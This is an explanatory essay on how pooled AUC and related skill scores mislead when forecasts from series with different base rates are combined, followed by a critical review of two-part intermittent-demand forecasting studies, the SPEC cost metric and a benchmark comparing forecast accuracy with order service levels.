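Suppose a supplier observes two items for 1,000 days each. Customers order the busy item on 500 days and the slow item on ten. A forecaster who knows nothing about timing gives the busy item a 50% chance of demand every day and the slow item a 1% chance. Within each item all the days tie, so each within-series AUC is 0.5. The pooled data contain 510 events and 1,490 non-events, which make 759,900 pairs:

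| Event from | Non-event from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy item | Slow item | 495,000 | right |
| Slow item | Busy item | 5,000 | wrong |
| Busy item | Busy item | 250,000 | tied |
| Slow item | Slow item | 9,900 | tied |

With ties counted as half, the pooled AUC is 624,950 / 759,900, or 0.82. This score comes entirely from ranking the item that sells more above the other.

In general, if a share $w$ of the pairs come from a single series,

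$$\text{pooled AUC}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{between}},$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ is the share of same-series pairs in the right order and $A_{\text{between}}$ is the corresponding share for pairs from different series. In the example these are 0.5 and 0.99, and $w$ is 0.34. With more series, $w$ is usually much smaller. If 500 items all have the same numbers of events and non-events, only one pair in 500 compares two days of the same item.

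The pooled figure of 0.82 is calculated correctly. Someone choosing a few item-days to check from the whole warehouse does better by choosing the busy item. But a supplier already knows from past orders which items are busy, and usually wants a model to forecast when the next order will come. A pooled AUC of 0.85 could come from a model that predicts timing well or from one that has learned little beyond each item's average.

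### Two islands

Meteorologists noticed this problem when they pooled forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, report that Hamill had earlier published a ROC curve that made five-day wind forecasts look far more skilful than experience suggested. To explain such results, they imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather from one day to the next.

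Daily maximum temperatures on the two islands follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. The event is a temperature above zero. For each of 40,000 days, the forecast probability was the share of 100 random temperatures from the island's own distribution that were above zero. These forecasts contain no information about the particular day, but the pooled skill scores rose steadily as $\alpha$ increased. With $\alpha=1$, the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, which implies a pooled AUC of about 0.84. With $\alpha=2$, it would be about 0.98.

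Such inflation also hides real differences between forecasts. If the climates differ enough to give even random forecasts an AUC of 0.98, a good forecasting system can improve on that by at most 0.02.

Pooling can also give some places much more influence than others. In another experiment, Hamill and Juras made forecasts useless on one island and good on the other, where forecasts and observations had a correlation of 0.9. The event was a temperature above 2. They then tripled the spread of temperatures on the second island without changing the correlation, which raised the event's frequency there from 3% to 26% of days. The equitable threat score for both islands combined, which compares hits with events and false alarms after allowing for hits expected by chance, rose from 0.19 to 0.50. This was close to the second island's own score of 0.53, because more than 98% of the hits now came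 from that island.

The effect is also large in real forecasts, at least for the equitable threat score. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States. Pooling all locations gave a score of about 0.42. Grouping locations by how often such rain fell, scoring each group separately and averaging the results gave only about 0.28.

Harbord (2015), in *Spurious skill*, connects these findings to an older statistical literature. Statisticians have known since at least 1903 that a measure calculated from combined groups can differ from its value in every group. In the extreme case, called Simpson's paradox, the combined measure has the opposite sign. Harbord notes that forecasters had recognized that combining groups can change the size of a measure, but apparently not that it can reverse the sign.

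The two items show how a reversal could happen with the AUC. Suppose the supplier builds a separate model for each, and both have a within-series AUC of 0.7. The models use different scales, and every score for the slow item is higher than every score for the busy one. Nearly all the pairs between items are then in the wrong order. The pooled AUC is about 0.25, much worse than guessing, even though both models rank the days for their own item usefully.

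### Combining curves from different places

Pooling can also reverse a comparison between two forecasts, even if every location has the same base rate. In *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the method of choosing a threshold for each location, adding up the hits and false alarms, and drawing one curve from the totals. Ideally, if one forecast's curve lies above another's at every location, its combined curve should too, but common ways of matching thresholds don't guarantee this.

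An example adapted from theirs shows why. At each of two locations, the event is a temperature in the top 5% of the local range. The better forecast has a correlation of 0.85 with the observed temperature and the weaker one 0.80. But the better forecast's values vary twice as widely at the second location. A threshold that flags 5% of days at the first location therefore flags 21% at the second, which is too strict in one place and too lax in the other. Combining the two gives a hit rate of 75% at a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. The weaker forecast, whose values vary equally at both locations, reaches 78% at the same false-alarm rate. (In Pic and colleagues' version, the weaker forecast has the uneven spread. That can't reverse the order, because mismatched thresholds make a forecast's combined curve lower, not higher.)

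They found a similar problem in real temperature forecasts for 2020. At two grid points, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a better curve than GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. The curves crossed when they combined the points using the method from GraphCast's evaluation, which sets each location's threshold according to the distance between its median temperature and the temperature that defines an event.

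Pic and colleagues propose correcting the scores at each location before combining them. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm replaces scores with observed event frequencies, merging neighbouring groups whenever a higher score has a lower frequency. Pic and colleagues then match points on the locations' curves, either by the ratio of flags to events or by where each curve meets a set of parallel downward-sloping lines. If one forecast is better than another at every location, both methods rank it higher overall. The parallel-line method would also give the forecaster who knows only the two items' averages an AUC of 0.5, because each item's curve is the diagonal, so the combined curve is too.

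Correcting the scores on the test data is risky when a series has few events, because the algorithm can fit chance patterns. With one event, random scores have an average AUC of 0.5 before the correction but about 0.75 after it. The method therefore suits long weather records better than items with one or two orders.

Pic, Zhang and colleagues also warn in *Spatial aggregation of ROC and PR curves*, a poster on the same work, that preserving the order of forecasts doesn't make a combined curve informative. When they compared forecasts of extreme heat around the world, no model was better everywhere, so there was no common order to preserve. The apparent gaps between models then depended partly on the combination method. Adding up counts also assumes that an event matters equally wherever it happens.

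### Easy non-events

In the two-item example, the forecaster can easily rank the slow item's 990 empty days below the busy item's orders. An analyst can produce the same effect within a single data set by including more cases in which an event was never likely.

Ecologists encounter this when they map where a species lives. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, simulated species at three levels of rarity and extended the maps over larger areas. Extending a map beyond a species' range adds many places where the model can easily predict that the species is absent. This affected the AUC but not the area under the precision–recall curve. That area and precision were both useful guides to how well a model could direct surveys for new populations.

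The item-day example shows the difference between adding ordinary non-events and adding easy ones:

| Test data | AUC | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|
| 100 events and 9,900 non-events | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 9,900 more non-events, drawn at random from the same distribution | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 9,900 more non-events, all scoring below every event | 0.96 | 0.27 |

Both additions halve the base rate. The AUC rises only with the easy non-events, because they change the distribution of scores among non-events. The AUC is independent of the base rate only if that distribution stays fixed. The precision–recall area falls when new non-events score above some of the events, but non-events at the bottom of the list do not affect precision at any event.

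A demand forecaster can add easy non-events without noticing. If customers never order at weekends and the model has learned this pattern, including weekends adds two empty days a week that score below every day with an order. A model with an AUC of 0.75 on working days would then have an AUC of about 0.82 on all days. Including discontinued items has the same effect. The precision–recall area avoids this inflation, but it still rewards a model for ranking busy items above quiet ones. In the two-item example, forecasting a constant average for each item gives a precision–recall area of about 0.5, twice the overall base rate of 25.5%.

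### Separating timing from averages

The most direct remedy is to compare only cases from the same series. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group of cases with a similar base rate separately, then averaging the scores weighted by group size. They warn that small groups give noisy scores and that a few extreme values can distort the average.

The choice of weights for averaging AUC across series matters a great deal when events are rare. Suppose two items each have 365 test days, one with 100 orders and the other with one, and the true AUC is 0.85 for both. Weighting by days gives them equal influence, and the average has a standard error of 0.12. Weighting by orders reduces the standard error to 0.025, but the average then reflects almost only the busy item. Neither weighting makes the AUC estimate for the item with one order more precise. Items without any orders still drop out, and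 the within-series AUC does not measure how well the forecasts identify the busiest items, which matters to a planner choosing among all the items.

Hamill and Juras also suggest redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as rainfall in the top tenth of the local range. This works for weather but is harder for orders, because an order either comes or doesn't. A forecaster could use longer periods for items ordered less often, but predicting whether an order will come this quarter is a different task from predicting whether one will come tomorrow.

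A simple way to check pooled results is to score a baseline that always forecasts each series' own average. If this baseline has a pooled AUC of 0.82 and the model has 0.85, the model improves on the baseline by only 0.03, although it exceeds 0.5 by 0.35. The averages should come from earlier data because, as Hamill and Juras point out, averages from the test period fit it too well and can make a real forecast seem less skilful than it is. Even with a fair baseline, the gain may come from better estimates of which series have more events rather than from better timing.

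Sampling error must also be estimated differently when cases come in series, because Hanley and McNeil's formula assumes that cases are independent. Suppose 200 orders come from 20 items, and a model gives all ten orders for an item the same score. The orders then count as only 20 independent cases, so at an AUC of 0.85 the standard error is about 0.054, not 0.017. An analyst can allow for this by drawing whole series at random with replacement, recalculating the AUC each time, and measuring how much the results vary.

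Resampling by series assumes that the series are independent, which may not be true either. Neighbouring places share weather, and dozens of items may share one customer, in which case the analyst should resample customers instead of items. If only a handful of series contain events, the resulting interval may still be unreliable. Minus and colleagues also caution that standard resampling may perform poorly for measures close to 0 or 1.

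Readers can judge much of this themselves if a study states how many events the test data contained, how many series those events came from and how many series had none. A pooled AUC based on 200 orders from 150 items is stronger evidence than the same AUC based on 200 orders from three items.

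## Forecasting demand occurrence for rarely ordered items

A planner who stocks spare parts needs to know when the next order will come and how large it will be. Most methods for intermittent demand combine these into an average quantity per day. Rožanec and Mladenić forecast them separately and used the AUC to evaluate the timing forecasts, so their study shows how the measure behaves on real orders.

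### Croston's method and the probability of demand

Ordinary exponential smoothing updates a forecast every day by moving it a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest demand. Suppose customers order 8 units about once every 50 days, an average of 0.16 a day. If the fraction is 0.1, each order raises the forecast by almost 0.8 units a day, about five times the average, and the forecast then falls until the next order. Planners usually restock just after an order has used up the stock, when the forecast is highest, so they buy too much.

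In 1972 J. D. Croston proposed smoothing the size of orders and the time between them separately. Let $z$ be the smoothed size and $r$ the smoothed interval in days. When an order for $y$ units arrives $q$ days after the previous one,

$$z\leftarrow \alpha y+(1-\alpha)z,\qquad r\leftarrow \alpha q+(1-\alpha)r,\qquad \text{forecast}=\frac{z}{r}.$$

Croston's method doesn't update its estimates on days without an order, so the forecast in the example stays near 8/50 = 0.16 units a day. The textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* calls the method an industry standard, but notes that it isn't designed to predict when a particular order will come. The method spreads the expected order evenly over the days until that order is due.

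The forecast is slightly too high on average, because the average of $1/r$ exceeds one divided by the average of $r$. The Syntetos–Boylan approximation corrects this by multiplying the forecast by $1-\alpha/2$. Croston's method also never lowers its forecast for a part that customers have stopped ordering. The Teunter–Syntetos–Babai method solves that problem by replacing the interval with a probability of demand, $p$, which changes every day:

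$$p\leftarrow\begin{cases}p+\beta(1-p)&\text{after a day with an order}\\(1-\beta)\,p&\text{after a day without one}\end{cases}\qquad \text{forecast}=pz.$$

The AUC can score $p$ directly, but $p$ may predict timing poorly. If a customer restocks exactly every 50 days and $\beta$ is 0.05, $p$ is about 5% just after an order and below 0.5% when the next one comes. Every order arrives when $p$ is at its lowest, so the AUC for that item is 0. If many customers order independently, the chance of an order is the same every day and no method can have an expected AUC above 0.5. With only a few customers, a long gap should raise the forecast, according to the textbook chapter, but neither Croston's method nor its successor raises it.

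### Why zeros upset ordinary error measures

Forecasters usually measure error as the average distance between forecast and demand (the mean absolute error) or as the root mean squared error, which penalizes large misses more. For 50 days containing a single order of 8 units, these measures give:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on any day | 0.16 | 1.13 |
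| 0.16 units every day | 0.31 | 1.12 |
| 8 units, one day early | 0.32 | 1.60 |

The mean absolute error favours never stocking the part. The squared error is almost the same for that policy as for forecasting the correct average, and it ranks the most useful forecast last. Percentage errors divide by actual demand, which is zero on 49 of the 50 days, so they are undefined on those days.

The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, divides a method's mean absolute error by that of a simple benchmark, usually a forecast that repeats the last value. A MASE below 1 means the method has a lower error than the benchmark. Scaling makes items with large and small orders comparable, but it doesn't change which forecast has the lowest error for a given item. The MASE is undefined if the benchmark makes no errors, as when there are no orders on any day.

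### Splitting the forecast in two

Rožanec and Mladenić avoided some of these problems by modelling the occurrence and the size of demand separately. Their 516 series covered 279 materials and 149 clients. The average demand intervals in their summary tables are evidently in working days, because each equals 783 divided by a whole number and three years contain about 783 weekdays. The median intermittent item therefore had demand on 31 days in three years, and the slowest items had demand on three days.

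The occurrence model was CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its inputs included the number of working days since the last order, the weekday of that order, the weekday being forecast, and the item's average interval between orders. Demand occurred in fewer than 6% of cases, so the model was trained with focal loss, which gives more weight to the cases it gets wrong. It was tested on six months of data, with forecasts 14 and 56 days ahead.

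One version used separate classifiers for intermittent and lumpy items, and another used a single classifier for everything. The single one did better, particularly on the 49 lumpy items, where its AUC was 0.91 against 0.74. The published article of 2022, which added Blaž Fortuna as an author, kept these results and tested more of the older methods. Rožanec and Mladenić report there:

| Method | AUC, 14 days ahead | AUC, 56 days ahead |
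|---|---|---|
| Croston | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Syntetos–Boylan approximation | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Willemain's resampling of past demand | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Teunter–Syntetos–Babai | 0.534 | 0.545 |
| Extreme learning machine (a simple neural network) | 0.693 | 0.702 |
| Separate classifiers by demand type | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Single classifier | 0.970 | 0.970 |

The preprint didn't include the extreme learning machine, so its older methods all scored between 0.50 and 0.54.

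### The cut at 0.5

Although the AUC needs no threshold, Rožanec and Mladenić converted the scores to yes-or-no predictions at a threshold of 0.5 in both versions before calculating it. Their figures are therefore balanced accuracies, which explains why several older methods scored exactly 0.5000, the result of predicting the same answer for every case. Without the threshold, forecasts from Croston's method differ between items and change after each order, so they would almost never give an AUC of exactly 0.5000.

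The cut is also hard to interpret for the older methods. Croston's method forecasts units per day, so a cut at 0.5 means half a unit. The forecast can exceed this every day for an item that customers order by the hundred, but may never reach it for one they order singly. The Teunter–Syntetos–Babai method has a probability that could have served as the score, but at a base rate of 6% a cut at 0.5 would rarely flag anything. A fairer comparison would have used the uncut scores of every method. Without them, the gap between 0.50 and 0.97 doesn't show how much better the new classifier ranks the days.

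The new classifier's 0.97 is still impressive as a balanced accuracy. It requires a hit rate of at least 94% and a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. How many of its flags were right depends on how the errors divide between misses and false alarms, and on how often customers order the item:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 6% base rate | Ordered once in 86 days | Ordered once in 261 days |
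|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 52% | 16% | 6% |
| 97% | 3% | 67% | 28% | 11% |
| 94% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mean interval for lumpy items was 86 days, and the longest interval in the data was 261 days. With the classifier in the middle row, two in three flags would be correct overall, but only one in nine would be correct for the slowest parts. Rožanec and Mladenić don't report the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell which row is closest to their classifier.

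### Could telling items apart explain 0.97?

A pooled score can be high simply because a model separates frequently ordered items from rarely ordered ones, as in the example of two items with constant forecasts. This could easily happen with Rožanec and Mladenić's data, since the intervals between orders range from 1.4 to 261 days and the classifier was given each item's average interval. They don't say whether they pooled all the item-days or averaged over items.

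Even if the items were pooled, knowing how often each one is ordered on average can't account for most of the result. Once a threshold is applied, a forecast that never changes for an item flags that item either every day or never. Based on the quartiles of the demand intervals, I estimate that the best choice of items to flag would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.7, and certainly less than 0.8. The classifier must therefore have predicted much of the timing correctly.

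Pooling would still hide how a classifier did on the slowest items. The slowest quarter of the intermittent items each had at most 11 days with demand in three years, so together they account for at most about one in twenty of all days with demand. A classifier could miss all of those days and still have an AUC of 0.97, if it caught all the other demand and had a false-alarm rate of 1%. Planners most need help with these items, because recent orders provide so little information.

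The data may also have made timing easier to predict than it would be for incoming orders. They record demand on the day the supplier shipped the goods, so a regular shipping schedule would appear as regular demand. Rožanec and Mladenić mention deliveries made only on certain days as a pattern a model can learn. Forecasting such a schedule may help a factory plan its work, but it doesn't show that the model can predict when a customer will order.

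Another reason for doubt is that the single classifier's AUC was 0.9700 at both horizons, although forecasts made 56 days ahead should be worse than those made 14 days ahead because they can't use the latest orders. When Rožanec and Mladenić combined the classifier with a size model that repeated the last order, the stock cost and one of the two scaled errors also matched to four decimal places. They suggest that the horizon matters little because demand for such items changes slowly. That could explain similar results, but identical size errors imply that the forecasts used the same past orders at both horizons. Anyone repeating the study should check that no input, including the number of days since the last order, contains information from after the forecast date.

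### What a forecasting error costs in stock

Besides the AUC, Rožanec and Mladenić used two versions of MASE to evaluate the predicted demand sizes and stock-keeping-oriented prediction error costs (SPEC) to evaluate the effect on inventory.

The first version of MASE covers only the days with actual demand, so it tests the size model as if the timing were perfect. The second should also measure the effect of false alarms, because it adds the days on which the classifier wrongly predicted demand, but the published figures suggest that it contains the same errors as the first on another scale. With the single classifier at the 14-day horizon, the second version is between 1.984 and 1.985 times the first for all seven size models, including one that picks a past order size at random. False alarms would have added different errors for different models.

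SPEC comes from Martin, Spitzer and Kühl (2020), in *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts*. They imagine a warehouse that receives a delivery equal to each day's forecast and ships whatever customers order. At the end of each day $t$, every unit that customers are still waiting for incurs a shortage cost, and every unit still on the shelf incurs a storage cost. Both grow with the number of days the unit has waited. With $y_i$ for demand and $f_i$ for the forecast on day $i$,

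$$\text{SPEC}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{t}(t-i+1)\max\{0,\ \alpha_1u_{it},\ \alpha_2v_{it}\},$$

$$u_{it}=\min\Big(y_i,\ \sum_{k\le i}y_k-\sum_{j\le t}f_j\Big),\qquad v_{it}=\min\Big(f_i,\ \sum_{k\le i}f_k-\sum_{j\le t}y_j\Big).$$

When positive, $u_{it}$ is the part of day $i$'s order still unfilled on day $t$, and $v_{it}$ is the part of day $i$'s delivery still in stock that day. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the relative costs of shortage and storage.

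In their worked example, Martin and colleagues weight a shortage three times as heavily as storage. A customer orders 8 units on day 9 of a 14-day series. Model A forecasts all 8 a day early, and model B forecasts only 4, also a day early. Model A stores 8 units for one day, which costs 8 × 0.25 = 2, so its SPEC is 2/14 = 0.14. Model B stores 4 units for a day and then leaves the customer 4 units short. The shortage costs 3 on the first day, 6 on the second and 9 on the third, and later deliveries never fully make it up. Model B's SPEC is 2.00.

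The root mean squared error ranks the models the other way, at 3.02 for A and 2.39 for B, because it penalizes A both for forecasting 8 units on the wrong day and for missing 8 on the right one. Model B has the lower SPEC only if storing a unit costs more than nine times as much as being short of one.

Martin and colleagues also compared SPEC with the estimated cost of forecasting errors for automotive spare parts and found a correlation of 0.96, against −0.02 for the mean absolute error. This is weaker support than it looks, because the estimated costs were for shortages and storage, which SPEC also adds up. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that SPEC keeps adding costs for a missing part until the end of the test, even if a real supplier would order an express delivery.

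Rožanec and Mladenić gave the two costs equal weight and reported the median SPEC across items. With the same single classifier and a 14-day horizon, they found:

| Size model | AUC | First MASE | Median SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item's most frequent order size | 0.97 | 0.476 | 95 |
| Last order size | 0.97 | 0.527 | 110 |
| Average of the last three orders | 0.97 | 0.491 | 245 |
| Exponential smoothing of past sizes | 0.97 | 0.461 | 1,343 |
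| Random past size | 0.97 | 0.727 | 2,035 |
| Machine learning, all items together | 0.97 | 0.530 | 39,918 |
| Machine learning, by demand type | 0.97 | 0.519 | 44,255 |

Exponential smoothing had the smallest size errors, but its SPEC cost was 14 times that of forecasting the most frequent size, probably because customers often order standard quantities. If a customer always orders 500 units, a forecast of 500 leaves no excess stock, while a forecast that is a few units too high each time builds up stock that adds to the SPEC cost every day.

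A higher AUC didn't always mean a lower cost either. With exponential smoothing for the sizes, the median SPEC was 1,211 for the classifiers with an AUC of 0.94 and 1,343 for the one with 0.97. Willemain's method, with an AUC of 0.5, had a median SPEC of 199, lower than five of the seven combinations in the table.

SPEC has faults that make these comparisons uncertain. Doubling every order and forecast doubles it, although Martin and colleagues list it as independent of scale. A single unwanted unit that arrives on the first day of a 130-day test adds about 33, so a SPEC of 95 is equivalent to about three such units and one of 44,255 to about 1,350. Whether that is a lot depends on the usual order size, which Rožanec and Mladenić don't report. They also don't report the SPEC of never stocking anything, which would have been a useful baseline. For the older neural-network method of Nasiri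 Pour and colleagues, the median SPEC rose from 1,715 in the preprint to 18.8 million in the published article, so implementation can matter more than the choice of method.

### A day early

The AUC counts a forecast for the wrong day as entirely wrong, even if it is off by only one day. Suppose customers order an item once every 50 working days, and over 250 working days a model flags only the day before each of the five orders. It misses all five days with demand and raises five false alarms on the 245 days without, so its AUC is 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 of a model that never flags any day.

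The early forecasts would be nearly perfect in a warehouse. If the planner brings in 8 units each time the model flags a day, the units spend one night in storage and every order goes out on time. SPEC with equal weights is 0.08 for these forecasts and 612 for never stocking the part.

A forecast that is a day late is worse than one that is a day early, because the customer has to wait, but the AUC doesn't distinguish between the two. Planners who can tolerate a few days' storage could instead forecast whether an order will come within the next five working days, though the resulting AUC wouldn't be comparable with one for single days.

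### Shuttle buses and household appliances

Rožanec, Petelin and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing with zero-inflated data*, applied the same two-part approach to problems outside warehousing. One application used electricity use to identify which household appliance was running. The first model detected whether there was any activity in each hour, with an AUC of 0.99, and the second identified the appliance. The first model used measurements from the same hour it classified, so this was detection rather than forecasting.

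The other application was forecasting passenger demand on three airport shuttle routes, a day ahead and in three-hour slots. Between 15% and 50% of slots had passengers, so demand was far more common than in the automotive data. The best classifiers had AUCs of 0.69, 0.79 and 0.69 on the three routes.

To compare them with models that forecast passenger numbers directly, Rožanec and colleagues turned those numbers into yes-or-no forecasts in three ways. For one linear regression on one route, the AUC depended heavily on the rule:

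| Rule for predicting demand | AUC |
|---|---|
| Forecast above 0.5 passengers | 0.71 |
| Forecast of at least 1 passenger | 0.58 |
| Any forecast above zero | 0.50 |

All three figures come from the same forecasts. Calculating the AUC directly from the forecast passenger numbers would have given a single figure and made the rules unnecessary.

For the classifiers, they chose the threshold that maximized the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (Peirce's score), which suits uncommon events better than a fixed threshold of 0.5. *A Sporadic Classification and Regression-Based Approach to Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Praveena and Prasanna Devi, 2024) uses sales from a grocery chain and also selects the threshold of its occurrence model before a second model forecasts the quantities.

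Predicting no passengers gave an AUC of 0.5 on the shuttle routes but often a better MASE than the trained models. On one route its MASE was 0.69, compared with 1.38 for the two-part model with the best AUC. This is odd because the MASE figures cover only slots that had passengers, where a forecast of zero is as wrong as a forecast of twice the true number. The trained models must often have been further off than that. Rožanec and colleagues conclude that their inputs contained some information about when people would travel but little about how many.

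### False zeros

False zeros, which come from empty shelves or unrecorded orders, have little effect on the AUC when events are rare. If 10 of the 100 orders in the item-day example went unrecorded at random, they would be mixed in with 9,900 true non-events, and the AUC would fall by less than 0.001. Measured precision at a threshold of 2 would fall from 18% to about 16%, because the model's correct flags on those 10 days would count as false alarms.

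Stockouts are rarely random, though. When a popular part runs out, its sales records show zeros for weeks, as if demand had stopped. A model trained on those records predicts less demand, so the planner orders less and the part runs out again. The AUC can stay high throughout because the test data contain the same false zeros.

Before training a model, a forecaster can look for false zeros by fitting a statistical model of demand to each item and checking for implausibly long runs of zeros. Research from 2025 takes this approach, then sorts the items by type of demand and uses different inputs for each type, which tends to improve forecasts. The check works best for items that are ordered often. If customers order a part on 20% of days, independently of other days, the probability of no orders in 40 days is about 1 in 7,500. For a part they order on 1% of days, it is 67%, so the forecaster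 can't tell from sales records alone whether the part was out of stock and would need stock records, if the company keeps them.

### Accuracy and service in 38 methods

*Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, September 2026) tested 38 forecasting methods on data from a company that supplies spare parts under contract. The company counts an order as filled only if every part in it is available. The data covered 4,021 parts over 81 months, and about 70% of the monthly figures were zero. Chin and colleagues fed each method's forecasts into the same restocking rule, then replayed 20,330 real orders.

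The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders. The rank correlation between accuracy and service was −0.56, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.26. Four of the methods illustrate the pattern, with stock relative to a forecast that repeats the last month:

| Method | Accuracy rank | Orders filled completely | Relative stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 56% | 0.96 |
| TimesFM, a pretrained neural network | 8 | 54% | 0.37 |
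| Croston | 35 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA, which forecasts totals over longer periods | 37 | 91% | 1.49 |

Croston's method and ADIDA forecast too much in months without demand. This lowers their measured accuracy, but the extra stock is available when an order arrives, so much of their advantage comes from holding more stock. When Chin and colleagues let each method use the safety margin that minimized its own costs, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. It was also weaker on a public set of Royal Air Force spare parts (−0.17), and positive (0.36) on retail sales with few months without sales. The last two figures are based on service for individual parts, because the public data don't group parts into orders.

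In one of the benchmark's experiments, Chin and colleagues multiplied all of TimesFM's forecasts for 500 parts by the same factor, which they varied from 0.5 to 2. They didn't calculate the AUC, but without a cutoff applied to the forecasts it would have been the same for every factor, because the scaling doesn't change the forecasts' order. Yet as the factor increased, the average share of months with demand in which the stock fully covered that demand rose from 52% to 72%, and the value of the stock rose about tenfold.

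They also tried a two-part forecast much like Rožanec and Mladenić's, estimating the probability of demand from past frequencies and its size with Chronos-2, another pretrained network. Multiplying the two raised the share of months covered from 78% to only 79%. Correcting Chronos-2's tendency to forecast too little raised the share to 92%, but the higher forecasts meant holding more stock.

One rule used the whole two-part forecast to stock enough of each part to meet demand with 70% probability. It set the stock level at zero for 61% of the parts, because zero stock already meets that target when a part has less than a 30% chance of any demand, however costly a shortage would be.
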